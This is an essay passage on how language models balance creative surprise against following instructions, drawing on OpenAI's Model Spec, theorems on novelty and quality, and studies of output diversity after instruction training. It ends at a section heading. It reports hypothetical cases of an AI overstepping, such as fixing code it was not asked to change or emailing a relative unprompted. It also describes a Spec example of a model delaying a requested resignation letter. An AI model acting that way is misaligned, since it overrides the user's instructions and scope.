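A model can depart from a creative request by accident. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants an unrhymed poem about a walk in the forest, with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line. Language models can miscount syllables. If the model is very unsure of its count, OpenAI wants it to write the poem and advise the user to check the lines. The user then knows which instruction the model may have broken and can decide whether an extra syllable matters.

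### Surprising content and surprising conduct

Suppose the parent has written the bedtime story themselves and asks a system only to correct the spelling. The system corrects the spelling but also adds a scene in which the lamp demands a glass of water. Even if the scene is the best part of the story, the parent now has to compare the two versions line by line to find out what else has changed, and may reasonably hesitate before handing over another story.

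Here the parent is surprised by what the system did, as well as by what is in the story. OpenAI covers this kind of case in the "Avoid overstepping" section of its February 2025 Model Spec. A model asked to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should not change anything the person did not ask it to change.

OpenAI illustrates this with computer code. A developer asks the model to add type annotations, which state what kind of data each part of a program handles, to a function meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug. It starts with 0 as the smallest number and replaces it only with something smaller, so for the list 3, 5, 8 it returns 0 instead of 3. The developer wants only the modified code, with no commentary. OpenAI approves a response that adds the annotations and leaves the bug alone, and counts fixing the bug as a violation. If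 a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug alone but tell the user about it.

The example also accidentally supports telling people about a suspected mistake instead of silently correcting it. In February 2025, the note in OpenAI's approved reply said the function could never return a negative number, when in fact it can never return a positive one. OpenAI (2025) had corrected the explanation by the October 2025 version. A user could have checked the mistaken note against the code, but a silent repair would have given them nothing to check.

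The risks are greater when a system can act as well as write. In February 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user having difficulties with a colleague, where the model may suggest how to approach the colleague but must never contact them on its own initiative. That September, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle that models should act only within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, including permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It compared this to a consultant agreeing a scope of work with a client. A system that wrote output B and then emailed it to the child's grandmother would have exceeded its scope, even though it used its latitude well in writing the story.

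In 2025, OpenAI asked for creative work that gives the user "delightful surprise", and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists "avoiding bad surprises" among the skills that more autonomous systems will need. The two aims are compatible because a user can reject an unexpected idea in a story but can't unsend an email that the system sent unexpectedly.

### Being told to surprise someone

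Sometimes the user asks for surprise outright. The best-known example comes from the French writer Jean Cocteau, who described it many years later. As a young man used to praise, he asked the ballet impresario Sergei Diaghilev one night in Paris why he was so reserved. Diaghilev replied, "Étonne-moi", or "Astonish me".

Cocteau could obey Diaghilev's instruction to surprise him only by doing something Diaghilev did not expect. This was possible even though Diaghilev was presumably expecting a surprise, because expecting a surprise is different from expecting any particular thing. Suppose a parent types "Surprise me", is certain that the system will comply, and can imagine ten equally likely ways for it to do so. The fact that there is a surprise carries 0 bits of surprisal, but each of the ten ways carries about 3.3 bits, and an eleventh that the parent had not imagined would carry more.

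For a request like this, step 2 of the argument is false, because the user asked to be surprised. Output A is predictable, so it fails to follow the instruction, as would a system that always chose the safest story.

Surprise is an unusual request, though, because nobody can tell from the output alone whether the system has fulfilled it. The sulking lamp may satisfy "Surprise me" the first time a user sees it but not the second, and even output A might be surprising after a week of talking furniture.

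The instruction is also very easy to satisfy badly. Output D would surprise the parent, as would a blank page or a recipe. Someone who says "Surprise me" wants to be surprised by something good, a condition that OpenAI's word "delightful" makes explicit. A system that attends only to the wording will therefore go wrong here even more easily than it does with the happy ending.

A request for surprise doesn't usually cancel the user's other instructions either. *Parade*, which Diaghilev's company performed in 1917, had a scenario by Cocteau and a score that includes a typewriter and a siren, and though very strange, it was still a ballet. A parent who writes "Surprise me with a short, happy story about a lighthouse keeper" is also asking for surprise within limits, and output C would still break one of them. If the parent writes only "Surprise me with a story", the ending is open and C satisfies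 the request.

### How developers write both values down

Developers have to decide how their models should treat users who don't say whether they want to be surprised. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI's Model Spec is especially useful here because the 2025 versions have separate sections on creativity and on overstepping, and the two sections have different ranks.

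The Spec gives a level of authority to each of its own instructions and to each instruction a model receives. In February 2025, the top level was "platform", OpenAI's own rules, which nobody else could override. The next levels were developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, then users, and finally guidelines, which are OpenAI's defaults. OpenAI also placed some defaults at the user level. A person has to override those explicitly, but can override a guideline by implication. For instance, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing.

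"Avoid overstepping" was a user-level default, while "Be creative", which came directly after it, was only a guideline. It encouraged models to go beyond the obvious, make unexpected connections and take some risks where appropriate, but not at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness.

Together, these rules give a fairly clear ranking of the lighthouse stories. The parent's request for a happy ending has user-level authority, so a guideline about creativity cannot justify output C. Output D is useless. Output A obeys the request but is obvious, and a bedtime story is a natural occasion for creativity, so B is the best response. If the parent explicitly asks to be surprised, the ranking stays the same but the reason changes, because surprise then has the same user-level authority as the happy ending.

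The difference in rank also makes creativity easier to switch off than the rule against overstepping. A user who asks for the wording of a fire-safety notice does not need to tell the model not to be imaginative, but a user who wants it to rewrite a paragraph while correcting the spelling has to say so. OpenAI explained the general reasoning in March 2026. Hints are meant to be enough to change guidelines, which cover matters such as tone and style. User-level defaults are there to make the model predictable, so they should not change without the user noticing.

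In OpenAI's best-known example of creativity, a user wants a name for a podcast about property in Las Vegas and asks for "something witty". The approved suggestions include "The House Always Wins", and the violations are "vegas living" and "homes in vegas", which OpenAI describes as common or clichéd. Because the user asked for wit, the dull names fail to follow both the request and the creativity guideline, so we can't tell from this example what OpenAI would want if the two conflicted.

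In a second, clearer example, a user needs a tweet announcing a 40 per cent discount on all baked goods for Mother's Day. One possible reply announces the discount in a single plain sentence. Like output A, it satisfies every part of the request, but OpenAI still marks it as a violation because it only repeats what the user provided.

The approved reply also takes some liberties. It contains three tweets although the user asked for one, and one of them advertises cronuts, which the bakery may not sell. But it presents the tweets as options and includes a question about whether to add anything about the brand, so the user can remove the cronuts. When the user then asks it to add free shipping on orders over $80, the model keeps one of the tweets almost word for word and adds the offer. The model has much less latitude in this second request because it is editing a text rather than inventing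 one.

By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the platform level with two levels called "root" and "system", but it left the rules on overstepping and creativity unchanged, including their rank and order. The new version also contained an example that is harder to reconcile with the rule against overstepping. A user who is quitting the next day asks for a resignation letter. Earlier conversations with the model show that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI approves a reply that delays the letter and suggests alternatives to consider first, and it treats simply writing the letter as a violation.

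In the terms used above, the model has put the user's long-term preferences ahead of their instruction. The argument for doing so is that someone who resigns in a temper may find it hard to get the job back, whereas answering a question takes a minute. That argument is weak when the request is for a story. If a parent had once mentioned wanting their child to understand grief, it would be odd for a system to hold back the happy lighthouse story until they had discussed it, because the parent can read both versions and choose.

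OpenAI reorganised the Spec again on 29 October 2026, this time around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The company removed most of its detailed style rules and now wants style to depend more on users' preferences, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. But the model should not let a user's history override the details of the current request, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If the parent has asked for a happy story, a record of them enjoying sad ones would therefore not be enough to justify output C.

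Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, asking them to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Adding "And everyone was happy" to output C would be too literal, and deciding that the parent would be better off with a sad story would be too liberal. OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they try to produce good judgement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character and virtue.

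Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI still warns that its models do not fully reflect the Spec, as Cornelißen points out, and models differ in how literally they interpret instructions. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, it described the model in its release notes as even stronger than GPT-4o at following precise instructions. In its prompting guide for developers, it added that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than earlier models, which were more inclined to guess what people meant. Users of such a model may need to state preferences they used to leave unsaid, including a preference for being surprised.

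A more literal model need not be duller, because it can do everything the parent said and still make bold choices about whatever they left open, as in output B. The danger is that it will do only what the parent said and treat anything they did not mention as unwanted. It will then write a plain story about a keeper, a lighthouse and a happy ending, and the parent will have to think of the lamp themselves.

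Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 Spec that applies directly to output C. In it, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, because they are least useful in situations the user did not foresee, and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may consider how a person would respond to new information or an overlooked possibility, and may point it out, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have already made. A system that predicts the parent would love output C can therefore write the happy story and mention that it has a sadder one.

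## Whether novelty must cost quality or obedience

A system that follows the parent's request has to give up output C, the sad story. The parent loses nothing if a story with a happy ending is just as good and surprising, but there may be no such story.

The University of Illinois describes the information theorist Lav Varshney's research as a search for limits on human, machine and combined human-machine creative systems, similar to the limits thermodynamics sets on the efficiency of engines.

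### The most novelty available at a given quality

In *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), Varshney asked how novel a system's work can be if it must also reach a certain quality. The paper's theorem covers what Boden calls combinational creativity. It measures novelty by Bayesian surprise relative to a collection of earlier works, the "inspiration set", rather than to one person's beliefs. Adding a new work changes the mix of works in the collection, and the work's novelty is the divergence between the old mix and the new one.

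Suppose the parent's shelf holds three books of three different kinds. A fourth book of one of those kinds has a novelty of about 0.08 wows, while a book of a new kind has log₂ (4/3), or about 0.42. Added to a shelf of 999 books, a book of a new kind has a novelty of only log₂ (1000/999), or about 0.0014 wows. Varshney's limit therefore depends on how mature the field is. A new bedtime story about lighthouses can change the field a good deal when few people have written one.

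We can write the limit as a function of the required quality q:

N*(q) = the highest average novelty of any system whose average quality is at least q.

Raising q can only remove systems from consideration, so N*(q) never increases as q rises. Varshney found that its form resembles the capacity–cost function of information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry for a given average cost. For example, a radio transmitter with less power can send less information per second. Novelty corresponds to information, and the quality requirement corresponds to the power limit. The resemblance is closest when Bayesian surprise measures novelty, because the information a channel carries is itself an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences.

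Varshney and Varshney (2023) state in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* that, on average, higher quality implies lower novelty, and vice versa. This is true of systems that have reached the limit of how much quality and novelty they can combine. A mediocre program, like a mediocre writer, can become better and more original at the same time.

In 2020 Varshney extended the theorem to works that must convey a message their maker intends. According to Issak's *Artistic Autonomy in AI Art* (2021), the extension shows that this requirement may reduce the work's quality, its novelty or both. The requirement concerns a maker's message to an audience rather than a user's request, but a request has the same mathematical effect because it also rules out some of the works a system could have made.

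### Five stories and one request

Five stories show the effect without information theory. Output E is new because it tells the whole story through the lighthouse keeper's shopping lists. It ends happily, with a list for a party, but it is hard to follow when read aloud. An editor scored all five outputs from 0 to 10 without considering the parent's request.

| Output | Novelty | Quality | Follows the request? |
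|---|---|---|---|
| A (predictable) | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| B (sulking lamp) | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| C (sad ending) | 6 | 9 | No |
| D (random words) | 10 | 0 | No |
| E (shopping lists) | 8 | 4 | Yes |

For each minimum quality, we can look for the most novel story, first among all five and then among the three that follow the request.

| Minimum quality | Most novel of all five | Most novel that follows the request |
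|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, with 10 | E, with 8 |
| 4 | E, with 8 | E, with 8 |
| 7 | C, with 6 | B, with 5 |
| 9 | C, with 6 | None |

The request lowers the best available novelty in the first and third rows, leaves it alone in the second and makes the standard unattainable in the fourth. It never raises it, and no request could, because the best item in part of a list cannot beat the best item in the whole list. (Varshney's theorem deals in averages, which allow some extra combinations. A system that alternated between C and E would average 7 for novelty and 6.5 for quality, which no single story here achieves. That is little use to a parent who wants one story tonight.)

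Following instructions can involve a sacrifice, but it doesn't have to. Novelty doesn't have to reduce quality either, since B beats A on both. Only a system that already writes the best stories available has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

How much is lost by following the request also depends on who scores the stories. The editor gave C a 9 for quality, but a parent whose child lies awake after sad stories might give it a 3. B then becomes the most novel story with a quality of at least 7, whether or not we apply the request. The parent loses only the random words by insisting on a happy ending. The mathematics uses a fixed standard of quality, and the editor's standard leaves out something the parent cares about. If the user's own standard already includes everything in the request, the user loses much less by having it followed than an outsider would think.

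Varshney and Varshney apply the theorem to safety, which they treat as one more constraint on what a system may produce, and conclude that "banality, the lack of creativity, follows from safety". This is too strong, because a constraint that removes only stories nobody would have chosen doesn't change the limit. They are less worried about the practical consequences, because they think applications that need safety, such as writing boilerplate, tend not to need creativity, while inspiring a poet needs creativity but not safety, though a bedtime story seems to need both.

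### Why constraints can still help

Many writers say they work better under constraints. Dr. Seuss wrote *Green Eggs and Ham* with only fifty different words. Varshney and Varshney acknowledge that people are often more creative under more constraints, and see no contradiction with the theorem. The theorem describes the best that any system could do, whereas the benefit to people, which they call a "computational phenomenon", concerns how a limited mind finds good ideas.

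Suppose there are 10,000 possible stories, of which 10 are excellent, and a writer has time to consider 20. If the writer picks those 20 at random, the chance of finding an excellent one is about 2 per cent. Now suppose the story must include a lamp that behaves like a child, and that only 100 stories meet this requirement, 5 of them excellent. The constraint rules out half the excellent stories but raises the chance of finding one among 20 to about 68 per cent.

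This works only because excellent stories are much more common among those that remain. A constraint that kept 100 stories at random would leave the writer's chance at 2 per cent, and one that excluded all ten excellent stories would reduce it to zero.

Constraints can also help by ruling out the most obvious idea. Neither writers nor language models choose ideas at random. If both tend to begin with a storm and a rescue, a parent who adds "no storms" to the request forces them to start with something else. The happy ending in the original request doesn't have this effect, because the obvious story already has one.

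In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this effect to build a test of creativity in programming. One model first solved an ordinary programming problem. A second model examined the solution and banned something it relied on, such as a particular operator or way of controlling the program's flow, and the first model had to solve the problem again without it. Each round added another ban and kept all the earlier ones, until the first model failed several times in a row. The bans were meant to push the first model towards programs with a different structure.

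The procedure produces novelty almost by design, because each rule forbids part of the previous answer. It doesn't show that the later programs are better, and a programmer with no reason to avoid loops would probably prefer the first one. *Green Eggs and Ham* doesn't show that constraints improve writing either, since nobody knows what Dr. Seuss would have written with a hundred words. The search example does show that a limited writer may do better with a constraint, even though an unlimited one could not.

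The useful constraints may therefore be ones the user doesn't care about for their own sake. The parent asks for "no storms" to get a less obvious story, and might be happy with a storm if the story were good enough.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argues for a much stricter limit on language models. He calculated that their creativity cannot exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and concluded that they can never reach a professional standard "under current design principles" (University of South Australia, 2025).

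The derivation is short. Cropley takes the standard definition and multiplies its two parts, so that creativity is effectiveness times novelty. He then argues that in a language model each is the reverse of the other. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains this with the sentence from Cropley's title, "The cat sat on the …". The word "mat" is very probable and therefore effective, but it isn't novel. "Growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. If E is effectiveness and novelty is 1 − E, then

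creativity = E × (1 − E) = ¼ − (E − ½)².

The squared term is never negative, so the result is at most ¼, which it reaches when effectiveness and novelty are both ½. Cropley places this score on a scale of human creativity at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work.

The algebra is correct, but the maximum depends entirely on the assumption that novelty equals 1 − E. Dolan notes that this linear relationship is a simplification. A slightly different curve, with novelty equal to 1 − E², would raise the maximum to about 0.38. If novelty and E could vary independently, the maximum would be 1.

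There is also little reason to think that a word's probability measures its effectiveness. A word can be improbable because it makes no sense or because many other words would also make sense. Suppose 200 words could sensibly complete "The cat sat on the", and a model gives each the same probability, 0.005. If that number also measured effectiveness, "piano", "newspaper" and "sofa" would all be nearly worthless endings, and they would get worse as we thought of more good alternatives.

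Whole stories create a further difficulty. Most of the surprise in output B comes from one idea, that the lamp is a child who won't go to bed. Once that idea is in place, the lamp's request for a glass of water is quite predictable. A model could write the story mostly from probable words and still surprise the parent, who would have thought the idea very unlikely. The idea may even have been a probable one for the model, but Cropley's formula doesn't account for the difference between the model's probabilities and the parent's expectations.

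The same formula would limit people too. A friend who knew a novelist well could assign probabilities to her next word, and by Cropley's reasoning her most effective words would be the ones the friend expected, but nobody would conclude from this that she could never write a professional novel.

Cropley's analysis also assumes that the model works alone, either always choosing the most probable word or sampling in a simple way, but many systems do more. AlphaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, repeatedly alters candidate programs and selects among them. When a system can run a program to see whether it works, a very improbable candidate can survive by passing the test, so effectiveness no longer depends on how likely the model was to write the program.

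Cropley supports the calculation with studies that placed AI stories and solutions at the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Those studies tested particular models, so they aren't evidence of a permanent limit. Results also depend heavily on the task. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) note that language models can score well above the 90th percentile when asked to name words as unrelated as possible. That test measures little besides how unrelated the words are, so a high score doesn't show professional creativity.

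Other definitions combine novelty and value without making one depend on the other. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) also multiply two factors, utility and learning, but learning depends mainly on surprise, and they describe a creative outcome as "implausible utility". Both factors can be high because the best ideas, on this view, are useful ones that people did not expect to be useful. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) treats newness, surprise and value as three separate quantities whose importance varies by field. How often useful ideas are surprising can't be worked out from either definition and has to be observed.

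### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Cropley's. They hold that a writer who satisfies enough constraints at once will produce something surprising as a matter of course. Their score for a writing choice X under constraints Y is the mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X), the entropy of the choice, is its average surprisal for a reader who doesn't know the constraints. H(X|Y) is the average surprisal that remains once the reader knows them. The constraints are everything the choice has to fit, including the characters, plot, wording and theme.

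Suppose a reader sees 1,024 equally likely things that the keeper might do next, which is 10 bits of entropy. Someone who knows the keeper's character and everything that has happened so far sees only four, which is 2 bits. The score is the difference, 8 bits. For a list of random words, knowing what came before doesn't help predict the next word, so the entropy is 10 bits both times and the score is 0. The subtraction therefore gives nonsense no credit, which surprisal alone cannot do.

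Zou and Xu illustrate the idea with a scene from the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective insults a woman in a bar because he thinks she is a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she really is the film star. This surprises the audience, but it follows from what the film has already shown: a prostitution ring that trades on such resemblances, a detective who knows nothing about Hollywood, and a partner who recognises her and enjoys saying nothing.

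Zou and Xu's general argument is that good choices are rare. If each of four independent constraints admits one choice in five, only 0.16% of choices satisfy all four. They infer that these choices must be improbable to someone who doesn't know the constraints, and that satisfying every constraint therefore rules out mediocrity.

Even if only one choice in a thousand fits the constraints, it can still be the one everybody expects. If a character picks up a ringing telephone, "Hello" may be the only word that suits her manners, the plot and the tone of the scene, and it is also the first word any reader would guess. Learning more about the constraints reduces the reader's remaining uncertainty about the word, but it cannot raise H(X), the uncertainty they had before learning it.

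The argument can be reconciled with the earlier calculation, in which a more detailed request left less room for surprise. Parents know what they typed, so the happy ending they asked for cannot surprise them, however tightly it constrains the system. But they don't know in advance that the lamp is afraid of missing something, and a constraint that arises inside the story can lead to an ending they did not foresee.

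Zou and Xu tested the score on 20 pairs of literary passages, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English, drawn from 13 authors. Each pair consisted of the original passage and a flatter version by a colleague with more than 20 years of professional writing experience, who replaced specific reactions and turns of plot with conventional ones. In a passage by Stephen King, for example, a character who felt a "bolt of fright" at the thought of going on stage instead felt "a little bit tired". Zou and Xu then used a small base model, Qwen1.5-7B, to measure each passage's average surprisal per token, first on its own and then with the preceding text. The passage's score was the difference between the two averages.

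The original scored higher in all 20 pairs, averaging 0.689 bits per token against 0.320 for the flatter versions. This suggests that the method can detect when a passage has lost its connection with what came before.

It is much weaker evidence that the score measures creative quality. The colleague set out to loosen the connection between each passage and its constraints that the score is supposed to measure. The original author also wrote the preceding text, so a rewrite by someone else would tend to match its vocabulary and style less well than the original passage did. A harder test would compare the original with an equally good continuation by another writer, or with one of the author's own rejected drafts. Zou and Xu published only two of the pairs, so other researchers cannot check how the colleague made the rest worse.

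The results don't support the claim that good writing is more surprising, either. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the original had a lower H(X) than the flatter version, meaning that it was less surprising to the model when the passage was given alone. Zou and Xu describe this as happening in "a small number" of pairs and attribute it to style, such as rare words and sentence length. They add, correctly, that their prediction was about the difference between the two entropies, but the experiment still gives little support for the "surprise" in calibrated surprise.

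A passage copied word for word from earlier in the book would probably score very high. It might have 4 bits of surprisal per token on its own and almost none after the model had seen the same words in the preceding text, giving it a score close to 4, more than five times the average for the originals. The base models that repeated themselves in Ono Filho's experiment would also have scored very high.

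The score is also a problematic target for a creative system. The companion paper, *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026), explains that a higher score means the constraints come closer to determining a single choice. That may be desirable in the last scene of a detective story. But if Y is only the parent's request, a system minimises H(X|Y) by writing the same story every time it receives that request. The score would then penalise diversity, even though the request allows many different stories.

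### What people and tests have measured

Cropley assumes that novelty and effectiveness always oppose each other, while Zou and Xu argue that surprise follows automatically from good work. Ratings of real outputs support a view between these two.

Schapiro and colleagues studied six open models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. They gave each model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and calculated which weights mattered most for each. They then strengthened the weights that were important for the creative prompts but not for the others, which changes the model without further training.

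As a test of whether the change worked, 720 recruited participants rated outputs without knowing which version of a model had written them. One task was the Alternative Uses Test, a standard psychological test that asks for unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Raters scored each answer for originality, surprise and utility.

Among the unaltered models' answers, utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise, so more unusual ideas tended to be less useful. But if usefulness were simply the reverse of originality, as in Cropley's formula, the correlation would be −1. A straight-line relationship with originality accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in utility, and one with surprise accounts for about two-fifths. Some answers must have been more original than others without being less useful.

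Even when novelty and quality are negatively correlated across a set of outputs, a better combination of the two may still be possible. The novelty and quality scores of the five lighthouse stories have a correlation of about −0.63, mostly because of the random words, yet B is both more novel and better than A. The correlation describes the set of outputs as a whole, whereas Varshney's theorem concerns the best a system could do.

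People found the altered models' answers more original and more surprising, with modest but noticeable average effects of 0.36 and 0.43 standard deviations. One answer suggested turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and attaching strips of wood. Raters scored it high on originality and surprise but below average on utility. Utility also fell in general, which Schapiro and colleagues consider an expected result of novelty, citing Varshney's theorem.

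They also combined the ratings for originality, surprise and utility into one measure called hypervolume. It is the volume of the rating space that the best answers cover, so it grows when a model's answers achieve better combinations of the three. The altered models scored 15.2 per cent higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If the gain is real, the original models had not reached any limit on combining these qualities, and the change produced better combinations as well as stranger answers. But the experiment cannot rule out that the change only traded usefulness for novelty.

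Strengthening the creative weights also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by about 3 percentage points. When the researchers tried to protect the weights that mattered for that test, accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that the models use many of the same weights for inventing things and for remembering facts, although the result may instead reflect a flaw in how they identified the weights.

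None of this measures obedience directly. The prompt for the Alternative Uses Test asked for "creative and unusual" uses, so an original but unhelpful answer still followed the prompt. The ratings show some tension between novelty and one kind of value, but a model could produce more novel answers with less of that value and still follow every instruction.

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because running a program shows whether it works. CreativeBench contains 1,859 problems. Some require a model to combine ideas from different areas of programming, and others are the problems with accumulating rules. Wang and colleagues multiply quality by novelty, as Cropley does, but they measure the two separately. Quality depends mainly on whether the program passes its tests, and novelty is how much it differs from a reference program in structure and text. A working but routine program gets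 a low score, and so does an original one that fails. The resulting rankings agreed fairly well with those of human experts (correlation 0.78).

Larger models were much better at combining ideas but improved less on the problems with accumulating rules. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models were "more correct but less divergent", meaning that their programs worked more often but differed less from the reference programs. This may be partly because a program can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce less variety.

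A less divergent model can still have a higher creativity score. Suppose a small model solves 40 per cent of the problems with an average novelty of 1, and a large one solves 60 per cent with an average novelty of 0.8. If failures score zero, the small model averages 0.40 and the large one 0.48. Someone who needs a working program will prefer the large model, but someone who plans to look through a hundred attempts for one strange idea might prefer the small one.

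Letting a model reason before answering helped mainly on problems with accumulating rules, and much less on combining ideas. If the same is true of stories, reasoning would help a model write a lighthouse story that avoids storms and rescues, but would be less help in combining ideas, such as linking a lamp and a child because both have a bedtime.

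## What instruction training does to novelty, and attempts to restore it

In CreativeBench, larger models wrote more working programs, but their programs differed less from the expected ones. Instruction training seems to have a similar effect on prose. A parent who sends the lighthouse request ten times may get ten competent stories, mostly about a storm and a rescue, even though the base model could have written many other kinds.

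### How training narrows the range of answers

Suppose a base model writes six kinds of lighthouse story. Storm stories make up 40 per cent of the total, and the other five kinds make up 12 per cent each. Readers like all six about equally, but the reward model scores storm stories 0.2 higher than the rest.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Left to run, it would end with the model writing only the highest-scoring story, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the penalty, the ideal result gives each output y a probability proportional to

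p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a storm story by e², or about 7.4, and storm stories rise from 40 per cent of the total to 83. If β is 0.05, they reach 97 per cent. A parent who asked ten times would have seen 4.6 kinds of story on average before training. Afterwards they would see 2.5 with the stronger penalty and 1.3 with the weaker one. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same ideal result.

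The details of training can exaggerate small differences further. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one request. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Four stories that score 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.2 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, as do four that score 6, 6, 6 and 10. A trivial preference within a group therefore counts as much as a strong one. Rare ideas also get few chances to be rewarded, because a kind of story that the model writes once in a hundred attempts appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight.

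None of this would narrow the range much if equally good stories got equal scores. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suspect that they don't. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. The reward models' scores also agreed less well with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues infer that reward models give different scores to answers people like equally, and that models trained on those scores then overvalue some of these answers. The inference is plausible, but the drop in agreement is weak evidence for it, because any imperfect measure does worse when the differences it has to detect are small.

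### Evidence that the range narrows

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) makes the cleanest comparison because it holds the base model fixed. It compares Llama 3.1, in two sizes, with four instruction-trained versions: one made by supervised fine-tuning, one by direct preference optimisation and two by longer training procedures.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 7. All the trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. Training had therefore amplified an existing bias, as the formula above would predict. In a game of hide-and-seek, the model hid from an opponent that could see its probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a perfectly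 random player would get about 71. The larger base model scored 51, the version with supervised fine-tuning scored 6, and the other three, whose training used preferences, scored between −30 and −38.

West and Potts also had three large models each write five four-line poems on each of four topics, then paid people to compare pairs for originality, pleasantness or simply which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on every topic, but never the one rated most pleasant. Preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the people whose rankings train reward models have similar tastes, they are teaching those models to favour pleasant poems over original ones.

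The contest was small, with four topics and fifteen poems on each. It also didn't penalise a model for getting the length wrong, because West and Potts kept generating until they had twenty poems of the right length from each model. This matters to a parent who asks only once and could get a poem of the wrong length.

Other studies have measured how varied instruction-trained models' answers are, without comparing them with those of the base versions. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, sent 1,100 requests to 20 models, ten times each, and used a trained classifier to group the answers. Two answers count as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names doesn't count as different. The paper reports the classifier's agreement with human labels as 79 per cent in one place and 71 per cent in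 another. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The smallest Llama model averaged 6.74, though many of its answers were poor. Asked five times for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota every time, while eight of the researchers each named a different car.

The benchmark also scores usefulness. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80 per cent chance of asking for another, and it gives no credit for repeats. Ten identical answers of perfect quality would score 2.24 out of 10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36.

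These models are old now, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) collected 64 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each of 100 NoveltyBench requests. On average, the answers to a request fell into only 2.8 distinct groups.

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar answers were in meaning, both within and between models, on a scale where 1 means identical. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

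Answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.1, are a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because any two lighthouse stories will resemble each other more than a lighthouse story resembles a recipe. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

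Jiang and colleagues also did not have people answer the same requests. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They also disputed the claim that the metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. Their correction hardly makes the models look more imaginative, since 90.2 per cent of the answers they examined in the original data mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving.

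Instruction training seems to hide much of the variety rather than remove it. When Zhang and colleagues left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight humans. Telling a model in advance to be unique helped much less. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for a startling poet's metaphor reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A parent who has already read a story about a storm can therefore do quite well by asking for a different one.

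### More novel than the base model, and less diverse

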